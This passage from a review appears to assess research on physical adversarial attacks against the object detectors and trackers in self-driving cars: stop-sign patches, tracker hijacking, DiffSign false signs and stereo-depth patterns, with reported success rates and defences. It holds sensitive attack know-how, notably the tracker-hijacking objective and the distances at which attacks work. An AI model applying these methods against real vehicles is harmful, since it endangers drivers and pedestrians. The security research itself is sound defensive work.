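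Chen and colleagues ran the most convincing control. They set a real stop sign beside each altered one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 miles per hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame. In the 405 frames with the sign designed to be detected as a person, it identified the altered sign as a stop sign in one frame and as a person in 190, and detected nothing there in the other 214. This is good evidence that the pattern caused the failure, at least for that detector. The patterns mostly failed on other detectors, several of which still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs. Researchers were still studying transfer in 2026, for example in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

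The "Invisible Cloak" result has the closest personnel ties to X-Lab but is probably the least informative about printing, because Yang and colleagues displayed the pattern on a 15-inch MacBook instead of printing it. They acknowledged that much would be lost in printing.

Zhao and colleagues attacked the same detector as the X-Lab team, so their results are the most useful comparison. Their success rates varied with distance and the type of attack, so a single figure would be misleading. Their attack for hiding a stop sign worked better from far away, with an average success rate of 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. They attributed this to the detector becoming harder to fool as the sign gets closer. Their attack for creating a false sign worked best at short range, succeeding over 98% of the time at 5 to 10 metres on the cloudy day.

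Eykholt and colleagues had less reliable results with false objects. Several copies of their sticker on a wall and a cupboard made YOLOv2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They had spent much less time on this attack and used fewer transformations, which could explain why it was less reliable even though a false object needs only one box to pass the threshold.

### Putting the real camera in the loop

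The 2018 remedies all rely on predictions of how a printer and camera will change a patch. Some later researchers have instead measured those changes during the optimisation.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues used a straight-through estimator to account for printing and photography. They printed the current version of an image, photographed it and ran the model on the photograph, so the loss included every real distortion. A printer has no usable gradient, so when they worked backwards from the loss, they treated printing and photography as leaving the image unchanged. Xu had argued in 2018 that sensing is not an identity function, but treating it as one does little harm here, because brightening a pixel in the file should also brighten it in the photograph, and their attack needs only the direction of the change.

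They tested this on six images, five of which an image classifier identified correctly. After an ordinary iterative attack, limited to changes of 4/255 per pixel value, the classifier got none right on the computer but three right once the images were printed. When the attack included real prints in its loop, the classifier got none right after printing. Six images is a tiny sample, and a classifier is an easier target than a detector. Xu and colleagues tested detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, without printing the patch. Changes of at most 8/255 in the patch cut a standard accuracy score from 43.29% to 4.22%.

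*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) replaced the printer with a projector. The researchers projected a pattern onto the object, photographed it, updated the pattern and repeated. Before that, they measured how much printing weakened an ordinary patch. YOLOv3's average confidence across five objects was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a patch added digitally, and 0.88 with the same patches printed on an industrial machine costing about $35,000. They made the patches using the default settings of DPatch, which they class as a digital attack, so the test is weak evidence about a patch optimised with NPS and TV.

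They also found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones, but about 78% differed even between photographs of an unchanging scene taken 30 seconds apart.

The projector makes it quick to test one pattern after another on the real object, and Biton and colleagues tried it outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. But it needs a stationary target, a suitable surface, a clear line of sight and a fairly stable environment. How well it works also depends on the surface colour and the strength of the projector relative to the surrounding light.

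## What the talk said about self-driving cars, and how it was received and tested

Zhong and colleagues ended the December talk by saying that physical attacks on neural-network object detectors are achievable "with careful setup" in a white-box setting. They said that defence is hard and that researchers still need a good metric for safety and security. They also said that safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars need models that resist adversarial examples.

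Only the claim about attacks is backed by a result, and that result is modest because the team had YOLOv3's weights and recommended a stable environment. The slides include no test of a defence and propose no metric. The call for a metric is still relevant, however, because much of the later research is about what an attack must do to a detector to change how a car drives.

The talk opened with accidents. The speakers first discussed Toyota's unintended acceleration, citing a CBS News story that put the death toll at 89. They quoted investigators who couldn't find the large throttle openings that owners had reported, but said this "does not mean it could not occur". They also quoted experts who had found "unprotected critical variables" and linked defects to unintended acceleration in vehicle tests. The speakers then discussed the car that had run into the back of a fire truck.

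These examples show that failures in cars can kill people, which is a good reason to study attacks on perception. But none of them is evidence of an attack, and they don't show whether attacks on perception would work on a road. The Toyota dispute was about throttle control and involved no camera or neural network, and the text on the fire-truck slide neither identifies the crash nor mentions tampering.

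### Reception

The talk seems to have attracted little attention outside the field. Searches in English and Chinese found no news article devoted to it. They found conference and video listings, a 2019 talk by X-Lab colleagues at the HITB security conference, and academic citations, including one in slides from VehicleSec 2023, a vehicle security meeting. Press stories about doctored stop signs and attacks on Teslas concern separate work by university groups and the Chinese company Tencent.

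Even a review that Zhong co-wrote leaves the talk out of its table of attacks. The review, *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), covers 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars. It drew mainly on papers from leading academic venues, which probably explains the omission.

The talk most clearly influenced its speakers' next project. In 2019, Jia, Zhong and Wei, with three co-authors, reproduced the vanishing attack and found that it usually failed once they added the next stage of a car's software.

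### Why a car can tolerate missed detections

That next stage is multiple object tracking (MOT). The tracker that Jia and colleagues studied keeps an estimate of each object's position and velocity, called a track. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, predicts where the object will be in the next frame. The tracker then matches the detector's new boxes to the predicted positions by how much they overlap, and corrects each track.

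Because detectors make mistakes, the tracker creates a track only after the detector finds an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes one only after R frames without a match. Jia and colleagues used recommended values from earlier research, setting H to the number of frames in 0.2 seconds and R to the number in two seconds. At 30 frames a second, H is 6 and R is 60.

A vanishing attack on an object that the car is already tracking must therefore fool the detector 60 times in a row. Missing one frame in 60 is a success rate of 98.3%, and it can still be enough to keep the track alive. This is where the paper's requirement of "over 98%" comes from. It is a count of frames, so an attack with a 98% success rate won't necessarily work. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of an unbroken run would be the per-frame rate multiplied by itself once for every frame:

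| Success rate per frame | Chance of fooling 5 frames in a row | Chance of fooling 60 frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | less than one in a billion |
| 90% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 90% | 30% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 89% |

Neighbouring frames in real video look nearly the same, so they aren't independent. Successes come in clusters, which makes a long run more likely than the table suggests. The table still shows why an attack whose success rate sounds impressive against a detector may have no effect on a tracker.

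It also shows how much the value of R matters. Jia and colleagues noted that deployed systems often use smaller values, so they also ran tests with R set to 5 and H to 2. They estimated that an attack would then need a success rate above 80%, rather than 98%. A higher R makes a tracker harder to attack, but it also makes the system keep reacting to objects for longer after they have gone.

With the recommended settings for the two thresholds, an attacker must succeed in 6 frames to achieve the talk's objective of adding a false object, but in 60 to achieve its other objective, removing a real one. If the attack succeeds in 90% of frames, the chance of 6 successes in a row is 53%.

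### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues developed an attack called tracker hijacking, which exploits the tracker's cautious design. The attack erases the real object's box and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the original object and calculates that the object is moving sideways.

The attacker has to choose the shift δ carefully. If d is the real box and M is the cost of matching a box to the existing track, which rises as they overlap less, the attacker solves

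maximise M(d + δ, track), subject to M(d + δ, track) ≤ λ,

where λ is the highest cost at which the tracker still accepts a match. The false box goes as far as it can without losing the track.

Suppose the real box is 100 pixels wide and the false one is 30 pixels to the left. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by total area, is 70/130, or about 0.54. If the filter treated the whole shift as motion, it would predict that the object would move another 30 pixels left in each of the next two frames. The track would then be 90 pixels from the real car, and the overlap would be 10/190, or about 0.05. When the detector again reports the car in its true place, the tracker no longer matches it to the same object.

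The old track can then persist for 60 frames, while the real car gets a new one only after 6 frames. If the patch is on a parked car, a passing vehicle may perceive a car cutting in front of it for two seconds and brake hard. If the patch is on the car ahead, that car seems to drift out of the lane and goes missing for 0.2 seconds. A vehicle at 30 mph covers only about 2.7 metres in that time, so the false emergency stop seems the more credible danger unless the attack continues.

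The researchers tested this on 20 clips they picked by hand from a random sample of 100 in the Berkeley Deep Drive collection of driving videos. Hijacking took two to three attacked frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for the reproduced 2018 attack. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections. The older attack sometimes worked because the camera car turned while the object was missing, so the object no longer lined up with its track when it reappeared.

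These results are less alarming than they sound, because all the tests were run digitally on recorded video and no car braked or crashed. Success meant only that the tracker could no longer match the real object to an existing track. The figure of nearly 100% also applies only when the patch has fooled the detector in all three frames.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *ControlLoc*. They found the 2019 method much less effective across several detectors and trackers, which they attributed to its not optimising erasing and fabricating together. Their own method finds the best place on the vehicle for the patch, then computes the pattern. It succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests, about four times the older method's rate. In outdoor tests with a printed patch on the back of a real car, its average success rate was 77.5%. The attacker still needs the detector's weights,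 but not the tracker's details.

### Testing the whole driving system

Jia and colleagues argued that researchers should judge attacks by their effect on tracking instead of detection. Shen and colleagues went further and asked whether an attack makes the car break a traffic rule or hit something. They found that only about a quarter of the work they reviewed had tested a whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the subject of the 2018 talk, the share was 7.4%. In a comparable review of drone security, every attack paper had tested a whole system.

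They then reproduced three stop-sign attacks, by Chen, Eykholt and Zhao and their colleagues, in a driving simulator. The simulated car approached an intersection at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. Chen's pattern made the car run the stop line only at 10 mph, and the other two never did. At 10 mph, both of those fooled the detector in 50 consecutive frames, but the car still stopped because it was already tracking the sign. Slow driving helped Chen's attack by giving the tracker more frames in which to lose the sign.

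A simulator may not reproduce what a camera would record. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, therefore printed full-size signs and filmed them from a driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, standard controllers and the route planner from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The five combinations of attack and detector succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, but none caused a stop-sign violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

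The attacks failed because of the distances at which they worked. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so it has to detect the sign from farther away than that. YOLOv3 still detected Zhao's altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. At 30 frames a second, the car crosses that stretch in about 11 frames, which is usually enough to start a track that needs six.

At close range, Zhao's pattern also worked much less well for Wang and colleagues than in the road tests Zhao's group had reported. YOLOv3 found the sign in every frame at 10 to 15 metres, whereas Zhao's group had succeeded about 70% of the time in drives at 6 and 30 km/h. The camera's path may be one reason. Wang and colleagues kept the sign at the roadside, as a driver would see it, and noted that earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign. Different copies of the detector could also explain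 some of the difference.

Tracking does not necessarily make cars safe. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to match the sizes at which a sign appears as a car approaches and the point at which the car has to brake, and the violation rate rose by around 70%. Ma and colleagues ran their hijacking attack against the full Apollo system in a simulator, where it caused collisions or unnecessary emergency stops 81.3% of the time on average. In another simulation, a patch on the back of a slow box truck made Apollo's camera-based perception miss the truck, and the car drove into it. That attack required access to the detector and data collected on the same road beforehand.

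Longer runs of missed detections are possible outside a simulator too. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes filming, from a moving car, a pedestrian with a patch on an A4 sheet attached to their chest. The detector YOLOv4-tiny missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds, about the time a tracker with the recommended settings takes to delete a track. But this happened over the last four metres, so the car averaged less than 2 metres per second, roughly walking pace. The test did not include a tracker or braking, and a car at normal speed would have detected the pedestrian long before those last four metres.

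### Cars on sale

Carmakers don't publish their models, so an attacker usually has to compute a pattern on one detector and hope it works on another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early success of this kind. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested published attacks more broadly, on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but that success didn't carry over to other functions. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than expected.

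Commercial systems commonly store a sign once they have detected it, which makes hiding one very difficult. Suppose a car has 30 independent chances to detect a sign and needs to detect it only once. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time on each chance would keep it hidden through all 30 about 4% of the time. A false sign with a 10% chance of being detected each time would be detected at least once about 96% of the time.

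Slow driving gives such a car more chances to detect each sign, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide one. Shen and colleagues found that slow driving helps the attacker when the car uses a tracker that eventually discards earlier detections.

False signs have done better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but most people don't. The researchers drove two commercial vehicles past such pictures ten times in each arrangement, clearing the car's memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. In a survey, 21% of people took DiffSign's images for real signs, compared with 90% for genuine ones.

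This is the strongest evidence that the talk's object fabrication could work on a production car, but the researchers watched the dashboard and didn't test whether the car slowed down. They tested driving behaviour only in simulation, where a false stop sign from DiffSign stopped the car in all ten runs. Zhao's older false sign never stopped it, because the system detected the sign only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision.

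DiffSign is also a different kind of attack from the 2018 patch, which the team optimised pixel by pixel for one detector. In digital tests, Zhao's pattern, made the same way as the 2018 patch, fooled YOLOv3 98.6% of the time but YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 less than 1% of the time. DiffSign, computed on YOLOv5, fooled seven other detectors between 42% and 100% of the time. This is unusual, because physical attacks on detectors generally transfer poorly between models, whether they use printed patterns, projected signals or three-dimensional camouflage. The evidence that any one pattern works across different kinds of sensor is even weaker.

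### Several sensors, and the problem of defence

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A flat printed pattern changes an object's colours but hardly changes its shape, so the lidar may still detect an obstacle that the camera misses. Lidar helps much less with a stop sign, because the car has to read the sign as well as detect it.

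Attackers can change an object's shape instead. Shen and colleagues list two attacks from 2021 on systems that fuse camera and lidar data, and both changed the shape of a solid object. One used traffic cones and rocks and was tested on a simulated driving system. Fusion therefore rules out printed patches, the easiest attack, but not misleading solid objects, which take more work to make.

The talk's remark that defence is hard also remained true until at least 2022. Shen and colleagues found 48 papers with new attacks and only 8 with effective new defences. Most defences looked for inconsistencies, for example between two sensors, and none aimed to prevent attacks. Only three of the eight papers tested their defence against an attacker trying to get round it. One of those three defences compared lidar detections with those from stereo cameras, which estimate distance from the difference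 between two views. It still caught attacks on both sensors at once, but it ran too slowly to keep up with the sensors' frame rates.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) later showed that simple repeating patterns can mislead stereo cameras without any adversarial optimisation. On one commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. Existing defences didn't stop it, so the researchers proposed a new one that uses the similarity scores from matching the two views to detect and suppress false depths.
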